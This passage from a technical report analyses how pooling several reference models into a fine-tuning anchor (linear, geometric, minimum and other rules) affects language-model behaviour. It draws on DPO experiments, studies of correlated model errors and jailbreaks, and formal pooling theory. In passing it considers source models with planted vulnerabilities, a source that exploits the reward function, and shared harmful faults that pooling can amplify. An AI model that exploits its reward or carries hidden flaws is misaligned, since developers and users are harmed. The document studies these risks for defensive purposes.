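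On SafeRLHF, all four schemes had higher average test accuracy than the original weights, but DPO with any one of six references beat every multiple-reference method. On UltraFeedback, accuracy weights with separate losses beat every single reference, though the error bars make this lead uncertain. Every other multiple-reference method again scored below six of the seven single references. The paper gives the accuracies only as bar charts.

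The weak seventh reference was Phi-3-Medium, the largest of the group. It was also the most confident, and it was often wrong. Both confidence-based schemes gave it most of the weight, so they performed about as badly as DPO with Phi-3 as the only reference. The accuracy-based weights were closer to uniform and worked best.

Long responses caused a different failure. On UltraFeedback, whose responses are much longer than SafeRLHF's, the original weights and the sliding window produced invalid gradients by the fifth batch. Lowering the learning rate and limiting gradient size did not help. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the harmonic anchor is to blame, because it subtracts one near-minimum from another, and small changes in the references' scores could make the difference unstable. This explanation seems incomplete, because the references are frozen and the logarithm of a weighted harmonic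 mean can't change by more than the largest change in their scores. The fixed weights also trained without this failure on the same data with the same anchor, so recalculating the weights during training looks like at least part of the problem.

### How much could the reference have mattered?

The gradient of the DPO loss explains why the choice of reference made so little difference. For one pair it is

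$$-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big).$$

The anchor appears only in $\sigma(-z)$, which controls how strongly the pair pushes the policy. The direction of the push is the same for every reference.

Wu and Echarghaoui also divided each log-probability by the length of the response and set $\beta$ to 0.1. If two references differ by half a nat per token in how much they favour the preferred response, switching between them changes $z$ by only 0.05. Near $z=0$, that changes the strength of the push by about 2.5%. Ordinary DPO does not divide by length, so a difference of 50 nats over the whole response would change $z$ by 5 and could reduce the push from 0.5 to 0.007. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show a large effect of any reference.

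The calculation makes the poor results of pooling harder to explain. For any one pair, all the penalties pull the gradient in the same direction, not in contradictory directions as Wu and Echarghaoui propose. With separate losses, the strength of the pull is an average of the strengths under the individual references. With the harmonic anchor, it also lies between the lowest and highest of them. Heavy weights on Phi-3 explain why the confidence-based schemes did badly, but not why nearly uniform weights did worse than six of seven single references on SafeRLHF. With five seeds and little tuning, chance or an implementation detail may have contributed.

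### What these tests leave out

Defenders of pooling can reply that this experiment did not include the geometric anchor. In DPO it would be the easiest anchor to compute, since its rescaling constant cancels, leaving only the weighted average of the references' log-ratios. Averaging the separate losses only approximates this, because it averages after applying $-\log\sigma$ instead of before. According to Wu and Echarghaoui, the experiments accompanying the exact geometric solution use only two references, so its behaviour with more is unknown.

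Le and colleagues included a baseline that optimizes the summed reverse-KL objective directly with PPO, which amounts to a geometric anchor. It reached 67.6% accuracy on a small dataset where DPO reached 93.9%. They blame the instability of reinforcement learning. Because there is no single-reference PPO run for comparison, we can't tell whether pooling lowered accuracy.

A further limitation is that Wu and Echarghaoui measured accuracy, which is how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability per token than the rejected one. Even on SafeRLHF, this doesn't measure how often the policy would write something harmful. The policy was also very small, and apart from Phi-3, the references performed similarly on both datasets. No reference had a planted fault for a pooling rule to suppress or an unusually good habit for it to preserve.

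DPO is a poor setting for such a test in any case, because it evaluates the anchor only on responses in the dataset. A penalty in reinforcement learning applies to responses the policy generates. If the policy begins to plant vulnerabilities that appear in no training pair, the anchor can penalize them in reinforcement learning but not in DPO.

Wu and Echarghaoui see the reference mainly as a check that the model still writes grammatical text, with the preference data supplying nearly everything else. They compare it to ridge regression, a method that fits coefficients $b$ to data by minimizing

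$$\|y-Xb\|^2+\lambda\|b-b_0\|^2.$$

Statisticians usually set the reference point $b_0$ to zero. They use the penalty only to keep the coefficients from becoming very large, not because they believe zero is a good answer. Wu and Echarghaoui observe that statisticians put their effort into choosing the penalty strength $\lambda$ and almost never pull the coefficients toward several promising guesses at once.

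The analogy is good, but it also supports the other side. If the data contain no information about some combination of coefficients, ridge regression leaves that combination at its value in $b_0$. Likewise, a KL-regularized policy keeps the anchor's probability ratio between two responses with equal reward. The reference can therefore have little effect on accuracy on the preference data and still determine behaviours the data don't cover. Many alignment properties concern such behaviours.

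### Two references with different purposes

A single reference is clearly inadequate when the developer wants two kinds of response and no single source often produces both. *Learning When to Think* (Lin, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to answer easy questions directly and reason at length about hard ones. One reference is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that usually answers at once, and the other is a version of that model trained to reason first.

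The anchor is an equal-weight linear pool. Reward then shifts the balance separately for each question. If $Z_f$ and $Z_s$ are the averages of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ over responses from the fast and slow references, the optimal policy takes the fast route with probability

$$\frac{Z_f}{Z_f+Z_s}.$$

The reward penalizes length, so the fast route dominates when both references answer correctly, and the slow route can dominate when only the long reasoning succeeds.

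All runs in the table trained on the same candidate responses. The score is for MathVision, a benchmark of visual math problems, and the share of slow answers covers three benchmarks.

| Anchor | MathVision score | Slow answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reference alone | 0.301 | 1.9% |
| Slow reference alone | 0.439 | 97.4% |
| Linear pool | 0.606 | 24.1% |
| Linear pool, trained with DPO | 0.568 | 29.4% |

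With one reference, the policy almost always used that reference's style. A geometric or minimum anchor would probably have worked badly here too, because each reference assigns very low probability to the other's style, which would nearly exclude that style from the anchor.

The method is sensitive to how the developer samples the data. The candidate set contained 70% fast responses, so the training weights had to be corrected to represent an equal pool. Without this correction, slow answers fell to 0.13% and the MathVision score fell to 0.260. In theory, the uncorrected data should have divided the share of slow answers by at most 2.33, which would leave about 10%. The trained policy was therefore far from the optimum for its actual anchor, and a pool's theoretical guarantees may not hold for such a policy.

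### Whether developers keep the penalty at all

The choice of reference has no effect if the penalty's coefficient is zero. *Recall-Extend Dynamics* (2025) describes the standard objective for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, as including a KL penalty toward one reference. But Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a popular training library, sets the coefficient to zero in its recipe for the related algorithm GSPO, to match the original work. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* also describes a run with a coefficient of zero, which trained the open model OLMo-2-7B for about a million episodes. The developers recorded the divergence from the reference but didn't penalize it. The divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased, which the lecture considers healthy.

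Those examples come largely from training with rewards a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct, where there may be less need to protect against an unreliable reward function. Other researchers still work on the penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives correct gradients for several versions of it and fixes an error in how GRPO weights its KL term when the samples come from an older policy. Public evidence doesn't establish how many leading developers keep a penalty in their final recipes.

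Distillation is different because the teachers' distributions supply the training signal, even with no reward and no penalty toward an initial model. Frontier developers do combine sources this way, as DeepSeek did with more than ten teachers. Simply adding a second teacher to preference training is less promising. When Le and colleagues added a distillation penalty toward the second model to ordinary DPO, accuracy on their three small datasets fell in every case, by 0.1 to 15.5 points.

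## What happens to agreement among the sources

When all the source models agree on how often a behaviour occurs, linear pooling preserves that rate. Under the other rules, a fault that every source shows 1% of the time can come to dominate the anchor. However, linear pooling can make two features correlated even if they are independent in every source.

### Identical sources

Whole-distribution unanimity requires that when all the sources have the same distribution, the pooling rule returns it. This is easy to satisfy. If every source gives a response the same probability, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all equal that probability, as do the minimum and the median. When this holds for every response, the pooled values already sum to one, so rescaling doesn't change them.

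The multiplicative pool is the exception because it makes likely responses even more likely when the sources agree. Suppose two identical sources each give flawed code a probability of 0.1 and sound code a probability of 0.9, with no other responses possible. The products are 0.01 and 0.81, so after rescaling, the pool gives flawed code a probability of about 0.012. With three such sources, the probability would be about 0.0014. If two sources each gave flawed code a probability of 0.3, the pool would give it about 0.16.

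Such shifts make sense only when the sources have separate evidence, as in Dietrich and List's climate-panel example. Copies of one model don't have separate evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew add that combining separate evidence can even reverse a shared opinion, because each expert's evidence might support a claim that the combined evidence refutes.

### A shared fault among different safe answers

Event unanimity is harder to satisfy. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both see a 50% chance of no rain. One thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and the other thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light. Their geometric pool raises the chance of no rain to about 51%.

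The change can be far larger. Suppose two equally weighted models can answer a prompt with safe phrasing A, safe phrasing B or a harmful output. Their most likely phrasings differ, but both models give the harmful output 1% of the time.

| Output | Source 1 | Source 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Minimum pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe phrasing A | 0.989999 | 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.083 | 0.0001 |
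| Safe phrasing B | 0.000001 | 0.989999 | 0.495 | 0.083 | 0.0001 |
| Harmful output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.834 | 0.9998 |

The linear pool keeps the probability of harm at 1%, while the geometric pool raises it to about 83% and the minimum pool to about 99.98%. The harmonic and multiplicative pools also exceed 98%. The median pool equals the linear pool here only because there are two sources. If three sources each put most of their probability on a different phrasing and 1% on the same harmful output, the median pool would be harmful more than 99.9% of the time.

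Before rescaling, the harmful output has a value of 0.01 under both the geometric and the minimum rule. The safe phrasings have values near zero because each is very unlikely under one of the sources. Rescaling divides all these values by their tiny total, which gives the harmful output most of the probability because it is the only output on which the sources agree.

A formula shows when this happens. Suppose every source gives harmful outputs the same total probability $h$. Take each source's distribution over harmful outputs alone, compute the weighted geometric mean for each output, and call the sum of these means $F_{\text{harm}}$. It is 1 if the sources cause harm in exactly the same way and close to 0 if they have almost no harmful output in common. Define $F_{\text{safe}}$ in the same way for safe outputs. The geometric pool's odds of harm are then

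$$\frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{F_{\text{harm}}}{F_{\text{safe}}}.$$

In the example, $F_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 and $F_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.002, so pooling multiplies the odds by almost 500. The same formula holds for the harmonic and minimum pools, with the geometric mean replaced by each pool's own mean.

The formula also helps the developer when the models' safe answers are alike and their harmful ones differ. If both models used the same safe phrasing 99% of the time, the remaining 1% could be split between two harmful outputs as unevenly as the safe phrasings above, again with each model favouring a different one. The geometric pool would then be harmful only 0.002% of the time.

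These rules are therefore likely to favor short stock replies. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, agents learned to say nothing, and an empty reply is the same whichever model produces it. Useful long answers vary much more. If three equally weighted sources differ by 0.05 nats per token, as in the earlier example, and their useful answers run to a thousand tokens, $F_{\text{safe}}$ is roughly $e^{-17}$. If each source also returned an empty reply one time in a million, a geometric pool of whole responses would return one about 95% of the time. This effect could help on dangerous requests, since brief refusals probably overlap more than detailed harmful answers do.

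Fine-tuning can correct a fault in the pool only if the reward function penalizes it. To bring harm back to 1% in the two-phrasing example, safe answers must earn a reward $6.2\beta$ higher than harmful ones with the geometric anchor, and $13.1\beta$ higher with the minimum.

### Ways to keep the shared rate

If the rule abstains instead of rescaling, the probability of harm stays at 1%. The unrescaled minimum gives the harmful output a probability of 0.01 and the safe phrasings a combined 0.000002, and it returns nothing the other 99% of the time. A single round of the algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* does the same when set to treat one of the two sources as safe.

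However, almost every answer given is harmful, and training can remove the abstentions. If every answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining earns 0 and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy gives the harmful output 99.5% of the time. If the harmful output earns 0 as well, its rate stays just under 1%.

Elkin and Pettigrew observe that a geometric pool depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which suggests another way to keep the rate. If the forecasters first pool their probabilities for "rain" and "no rain", and then divide the rain into heavy and light, the chance of no rain stays at 50%. A developer could likewise pool the total probabilities of safe and harmful outputs, and then pool within each group. But this requires a way to recognize every harmful output, and a developer who had one could penalize those outputs directly.

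### How often real models share faults

A fault grows in this way only if the sources share it and agree more closely about the faulty outputs than about the good ones. Recent research gives strong evidence that models share faults.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A developer therefore can't count on more accurate models to make more varied errors.

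Agreement was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

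Evidence from code is closer to this report's running example. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers worked separately from one specification for missile-defence software, but used AI coding agents instead of human programmers. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screening. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake, which appeared in programs from several companies' agents, was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

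Majority voting among three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original average, and voting is good at outvoting one bad program. It couldn't correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Harmful compliance seems less uniform. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from any model, only 18 drew one from all seven, and 159 drew one from exactly one model. That is encouraging, but the failures were far from independent. Each of the 509 prompts drew harmful responses from three models on average, compared with about 1.1 if the models had failed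 independently at the same overall rate. Some of that difference arises because many of the 6,000 prompts were benign. Of the 509 prompts, 43 drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models and no others, which is a good reason to choose sources from different families. However, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the success rates of individual jailbreaks correlated at about 0.8 between small models from separate pretraining runs.

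None of these studies compares $F_{\text{harm}}$ with $F_{\text{safe}}$. On a multiple-choice question, models that are right also give identical answers, so a shared wrong answer has no special advantage in the pool. Two programs with the same geometric mistake can differ in their names, comments and layout as much as two correct programs do. The severe problem is therefore most plausible when the bad output is short or standardized and the good answers are long and varied. A planted vulnerability in a long program would gain less from pooling, unless the sources also wrote the rest of the flawed program more alike than they wrote sound programs.

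### Features that are independent in every source

Linear pools preserve rates that the sources agree on but usually break independence. Suppose X means that a response contains flawed code, and Y means that it assures the user the code is safe. X and Y are independent within each source, and each appears 90% of the time in one source and 10% of the time in the other. The table shows the probabilities of the four combinations of X and Y under equal-weight pools.

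| Pool | Both X and Y | Exactly one | Neither | Chance of Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 82% |
| Geometric | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Harmonic | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 10% |

In every pool here, half the responses contain flawed code and half contain reassurance, so 25% would contain both if the two were independent. The geometric and multiplicative pools both match that figure. In the linear pool, 41% of responses contain both, because a response with flawed code is more likely to have come from the source that also tends to reassure. The minimum pool makes flawed code and reassurance less likely to appear together than if they were independent. It nearly eliminates the combination typical of each source and keeps flawed code without reassurance and reassurance without flawed code, which both sources produce at a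 modest rate.

With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the linear pool's probability of X and Y together exceeds the product of its separate probabilities by

$$w(1-w)\,\big(p_1(X)-p_2(X)\big)\,\big(p_1(Y)-p_2(Y)\big).$$

This is zero only if one source has all the weight or the sources agree on the rate of X or of Y. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to Laddaga (1977) and to Lehrer and Wagner (1983). According to Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (1999), Yule had already recognized in 1903 that averaging two distributions can hide an independence they share.

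An induced correlation like this could harm users, who are more likely to run flawed code when it comes with a reassurance. The linear pool produces that combination 41% of the time instead of 25%. But a monitor can also use the correlation, by treating reassurance as a sign that the code may be flawed.

The link also lets a reward for one feature change the other. If the reward function favours reassuring responses by $3\beta$ and ignores code quality, the policy trained with the linear anchor writes flawed code 79% of the time. If the reward function instead favours responses without reassurance by the same amount, the rate is 21%. With the geometric anchor, the rate stays at 50% in both cases.

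The example also shows why a rule can't easily satisfy both event unanimity and independence preservation. Each source produces exactly one of the two features 18% of the time, so event unanimity requires the pool to do the same. Since each source gives X and Y the same rate, suppose the pool does too, and call that rate $x$. Independence then requires $2x(1-x)=0.18$, whose only solutions are 0.1 and 0.9, so the pool would have to adopt one source's rates and ignore the other's.

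### Which independences can survive

The geometric pool keeps X and Y independent in the table, where they are the only two events in the model. Pennock and Wellman note that geometric pooling always preserves independence in that case. But if a third event depends on both, the pool will usually make X and Y dependent.

Real responses always contain such further detail, including their exact wording. Suppose the two sources word their responses identically except when flawed code and reassurance occur together, where the geometric means of their wording probabilities sum to only 0.1. The geometric pool then produces both features in 3.2% of responses, compared with 12.6% if the two features were independent. Disagreement about wording changes the rate of a behaviour for the same reason as in the shared-fault example.

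Geometric pooling does preserve the structure of a Markov network, in which lines join related features and each feature is independent of all the others once its direct neighbours are known. Pennock and Wellman prove that if all the sources fit the same network, so does their geometric pool. With every other feature held fixed, the pool's log-odds for a feature are the weighted average of the sources' log-odds, so they depend only on the feature's direct neighbours if every source's log-odds do. When the sources have different networks, the pool fits a network that contains all their lines.

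Geometric pooling doesn't always preserve the structure of a Bayesian network, which uses arrows to show which features depend on which. If two unrelated features both influence a third, the pool's network may need to connect those two directly. A linear pool's network generally needs to connect every pair of features. But the structure that geometric pooling keeps is hard to use in evaluations of language models, because testers usually count how often behaviours occur together without holding the rest of the response fixed.

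With five or more possible outputs, no pooling rule in the first section's table can preserve every independence the sources agree on unless it always copies one source. This follows from a 1987 theorem by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner, which Pennock and Wellman restate. The theorem covers any rule that calculates a value for each output from the sources' probabilities for that output and then rescales the values.

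Pennock and Wellman then ask whether a rule could preserve independence just between the basic features, and not between complicated combinations of them. A rule that ignores the sources and always returns a uniform distribution does so. Requiring whole-distribution unanimity as well rules this out, and they prove that the only remaining option is to copy one source. In their proof, preserving these independences forces the pool to be a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant. Unanimity removes the constant, which leaves a linear pool, and linear pools break independence even between two features unless one source has all the weight.

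Genest and Wagner took their theorem as a reason to stop requiring pooling rules to preserve independence. That seems right when the requirement covers every pair of events, including many that nobody would think to name. Dietrich and List's objection to protecting accidental independences also applies to language models, since two habits may be independent in every source only because nothing in training connected them.

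*Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner, 2009) suggests the more modest goal of preserving the independences that matter in a particular set of distributions, rather than finding one rule for every possible set of opinions. A developer with a fixed set of models could do something similar for a few important behaviours, although the models' distributions change with every prompt.

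A developer may want the rate of harmful output to be the same whatever language the user writes in. Each prompt has its own pool, so the pools for different languages must have the same rate. If each source's rate is the same in two languages, the linear pool's rate is too, because it averages the same numbers. The geometric pool's rate can still differ. Suppose the models in the shared-fault example preferred the same safe phrasing in English but different safe phrasings in Swahili. Every source would be harmful 1% of the time in both languages, but their geometric pool would be harmful 1% of the time in English and 83% in Swahili.

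## Whether pooling and fine-tuning can change places

A developer with several source models can pool them into an anchor and fine-tune one policy against it, or fine-tune each source separately and pool the results. If training reaches its exact optimum, geometric pooling gives the same model in either order. The other pooling rules generally give two different models, so the rate of a harmful behaviour can depend on which step comes first.

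### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The comparison rests on the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning that Korbak and colleagues defend, with the anchor as the prior and $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $Z$ its normalizing constant, the objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

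$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective brings the policy as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior $\pi^*$. The last term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\beta\log Z$ is the highest value the objective can reach with that anchor.

Hard rules fit the same scheme. If a developer discards every response that contains a curse, the likelihood is 0 for those responses and 1 for the rest, so the rest keep their relative probabilities.

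The "evidence" in this update is only the reward function's scores. If the reward function mistakenly gives flattery high scores, the update makes flattery more probable, as if evidence supported it.

### The effect of the normalizing constants

Fine-tuning source $i$ on its own gives

$$\pi_i(y)=\frac{p_i(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_i},\qquad Z_i=\sum_y p_i(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The reward multiplies every source's probability for a response by the same factor, but the constant $Z_i$ differs from source to source. The geometric pool of the tuned models, before rescaling, is

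$$\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}=\left[\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}\right]\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\right)\prod_i Z_i^{-w_i}.$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so rescaling removes it. When the weights sum to one, the rest is the pooled anchor multiplied by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Fine-tuning the pooled anchor produces the same result, so geometric pooling is externally Bayesian.

Suppose two equally weighted sources produce a behaviour with probabilities 0.2 and 0.01, there is only one alternative response, and the reward multiplies the behaviour's odds by 10. The table shows the behaviour's final probability.

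| Pool | Pool, then fine-tune | Fine-tune, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.540 | 0.403 |
| Geometric | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Harmonic | 0.177 | 0.272 |
| Minimum | 0.111 | 0.243 |
| Multiplicative | 0.025 | 0.202 |

The multiplicative pool's weights sum to two here, so pooling the tuned models applies the reward twice and multiplies the odds by 100. The linear, harmonic and minimum pools apply the reward once in either order, but fine-tuning before pooling divides the sources by different constants, which changes their relative influence. For example, fine-tuning raises the first source's rate to 71%, leaving 29% for the alternative. The minimum pool uses that 29% as its value for the alternative, which raises the behaviour's share.

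For the linear pool, a change of weights repairs the inconsistency. Fine-tuning the pooled anchor gives

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_j w_jZ_j}=\sum_i\left(\frac{w_iZ_i}{\sum_j w_jZ_j}\right)\pi_i(y),$$

so a developer who tunes first can get the same result by multiplying each weight by that source's constant. In the example the constants are 2.8 and 1.09, and the equal weights become 0.72 and 0.28. Averaging the tuned rates of 0.714 and 0.092 with these weights gives 0.540.

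The correction gives more weight to the source that already favoured rewarded outputs, just as a Bayesian would revise beliefs about which source is right, with the reward as evidence. The shift can be large. If every response from one of three equally weighted sources earns 0.7 and every response from the other two earns 0.5, then at $\beta=0.1$ the first source's share of the tuned policy rises from a third to 79%. This increase is desirable if the first source's responses are better, but harmful if that source has learned to exploit the reward function.

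### Sources tuned on different rewards

The same algebra covers sources with different reward functions $r_i$. Their geometric pool is

$$\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\left[\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}\right]\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(y)\right),$$

which is the pooled base model tuned on the weighted average reward. If the penalty coefficients also differ, $w_i/\beta_i$ replaces $w_i/\beta$, and a source trained with a weaker penalty has more influence than its weight suggests.

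*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this to combine models tuned from one reference on separate objectives, without retraining when the weights on those objectives change. The method adds the models' log-probabilities and picks one token at a time. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) has the same aim for image generators.

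In theory, pooling these specialists should match a model retrained on the averaged reward. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, the pool generally did better than retraining when the task was summarization and the objectives were quality and faithfulness, but worse when the objectives were harmlessness and humour. With equal weight on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its reward was 12.8% higher than that from averaging the models' parameters. Shi and colleagues couldn't directly measure how far their pool had moved from the reference, so some of its reward may come from moving further than retraining did.

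Averaging also weakens safety training that only one source received. Suppose one of three equally weighted specialists was trained with a reward $3\beta$ higher for sound code than for flawed code, which reduces the odds of flawed code by a factor of 20. In the geometric pool, the reward difference shrinks to $\beta$, and the odds fall by a factor of only 2.7.

### Which rules are consistent, and what they give up

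Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described every externally Bayesian rule and found conditions under which the geometric pool is the only one. The main condition, as stated in Roche's *Composite Bayesian inference* (2019), is that the pool's value for an output depends, apart from rescaling, only on the sources' probabilities for that output. The weights must then sum to one. *LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends geometric pooling for distributions elicited from language models, but it omits the condition and describes the geometric pool as the only externally Bayesian rule.

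Without that condition, the weights can depend on the sources' distributions. Dietrich and List explain that such a rule is still externally Bayesian if updating every source on the same evidence never changes the weights. A common reward shifts all the sources' log-ratios between two responses equally, so the differences between those log-ratios stay the same. A developer could therefore give less weight to a source whose log-ratios are far from the others' and still get the same result whether it pools or fine-tunes first. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that exclude such rules technical and not compelling in themselves.

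Roche describes another exception, in which the weights vary by response. For each response, the rule averages the sources' log-odds against one fixed reference response. A developer could then trust one source more on code and another on prose, which linear pooling doesn't allow within a single prompt. However, the result depends on the reference response.

External Bayesianity conflicts with event-wise independence. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, prove that no rule can satisfy event-wise independence and commute with hard filters unless it always copies one source. If every source gives a set of responses probability zero, filtering out that set changes no source, so it must not change the pool either, and the pool must also give the set probability zero. Only linear pools satisfy both this requirement and event-wise independence. But when the sources disagree about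 how much probability a filter removes, a linear pool needs corrected weights to commute with the filter, unless one source has all the weight.

Russell and colleagues also prove a conflict with event unanimity for rules that treat all sources alike and all responses alike.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: source 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Case 1: source 2 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
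| Case 1: pool | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Case 2: source 1 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Case 2: source 2 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| Case 2: pool | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |

Event unanimity fixes C at 1/5 in case 1 and A at 3/7 in case 2, and equal treatment splits the remainder evenly between the other two. Once B is filtered out, source 1 gives odds of 3 to 1 for A over C in both cases, and source 2 gives even odds. A rule that pools after filtering therefore has the same inputs in both cases and must give the same odds. But filtering after pooling gives odds of 2 to 1 in case 1 and 3 to 2 in case 2. A developer who wants to preserve every rate the sources share, as linear pooling does, therefore has to accept that the order of pooling and filtering matters.

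### Shared and private evidence

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that reaches every source. Dietrich and List think it is the right requirement when the sources have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. For private evidence, they propose individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that updating one source on its own evidence and then pooling give the same result as pooling first and then updating the pool on that evidence.

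Only multiplicative pools satisfy this requirement. The proof starts with every source uniform and updates the sources one at a time, using each source's actual distribution as the likelihood. Each step must multiply the pool by that distribution, so the final pool is the product of all the sources' distributions and the pool that the rule returns for uniform sources. A geometric pool passes on only a fraction of each private update. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it as the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is of average strength among the sources, and questions why anyone should average evidence.

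A plain product counts shared background knowledge once per source. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) removes the extra copies by dividing the product of $K$ opinions by the shared prior raised to the power $K-1$. When two people with independent evidence are each 75% confident in a claim, the group should be 90% confident if they started at 50%, but only 50% confident if they started at 90%, because in the second case both have evidence against the claim.

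For specialists fine-tuned from one checkpoint $p_0$, the checkpoint is the shared prior, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{\prod_i\pi_i(y)}{p_0(y)^{K-1}}\;\propto\;p_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i r_i(y)\right).$$

Dietrich's formula adds the specialists' rewards, while an equal-weight geometric pool averages them. Suppose the checkpoint writes flawed code 10% of the time, flawed and sound code are the only two responses, and each of three specialists has a third of the checkpoint's odds of writing flawed code. Each specialist then writes flawed code 3.6% of the time, and so does their geometric pool. Dietrich's formula gives 0.4%. The plain product of the specialists also adds their rewards but counts the checkpoint three times, which gives 0.005%.

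The 0.4% figure is right if the three reward functions contain independent evidence that the code is bad. If they came from the same human ratings, the formula would count those ratings three times and magnify any error in them. Suppose each reward function mistakenly triples the odds of flattery, from a base rate of 10%. Each specialist and their geometric pool would flatter 25% of the time, but the formula would give 75%. This is a serious risk because language models share many errors.

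For models from different companies, no available distribution represents exactly what they have in common, so the shared part can't be divided out. Roche notes that weights summing to one treat the sources as completely redundant and tend to be too cautious, while weights of one each treat them as independent and can be overconfident. He prefers to learn the weights from examples with known answers. A developer could do this more easily for factual questions than for hidden vulnerabilities.

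Dietrich (2019) proves in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that no fixed pooling rule handles both shared and private graded evidence. Geometric rules fail because shared evidence requires weights that sum to one, while private evidence requires each weight to equal one. Hard filters are an exception, because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged. If a filter removes a category of responses from just one source, every geometric or multiplicative pool that gives that source positive weight loses the category too.

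### Adjusting one rate at a time

A developer may have full access to one model but know only how often other models show certain behaviours, perhaps from published evaluations. Jeffrey conditioning can use these frequencies. It sets an event's probability to a new value and keeps the relative probabilities of outcomes within the event, and within its complement, unchanged.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, combine it with pooling. Suppose a person is 40% confident that a candidate will win and reads a columnist who is 80% confident. The person pools the two numbers and adjusts all other beliefs by Jeffrey conditioning. Later the person reads about another candidate and does the same. The order of reading shouldn't matter, and multiplicative pooling is the only rule that always ensures this, provided the rule meets four conditions:

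- swapping the two opinions changes nothing;
- pooling two opinions of 50% gives 50%;
- small changes in an opinion never cause jumps;
- with one opinion fixed at 50%, raising the other raises the result.

Multiplicative pooling combines 40% and 80% into 73%. In a worked example, a reader sees two columns about different candidates, and the second columnist gives the second candidate a 60% chance. The reader ends up 62% confident that both candidates will win, whichever column comes first. With simple averaging, that confidence would be 45.6% in one order and 47.9% in the other. Order doesn't affect multiplicative pooling because each column multiplies the weight of each possibility by a fixed factor, and factors can be multiplied in any order.

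Geometric pooling fails this test even though it is externally Bayesian. In this test each columnist brings new evidence, as in the private case, whereas external Bayesianity concerns updating everyone on the same evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg also limit their result to equally competent and well-informed sources, and a developer can't assume the models are equally competent and well-informed if one may be compromised.

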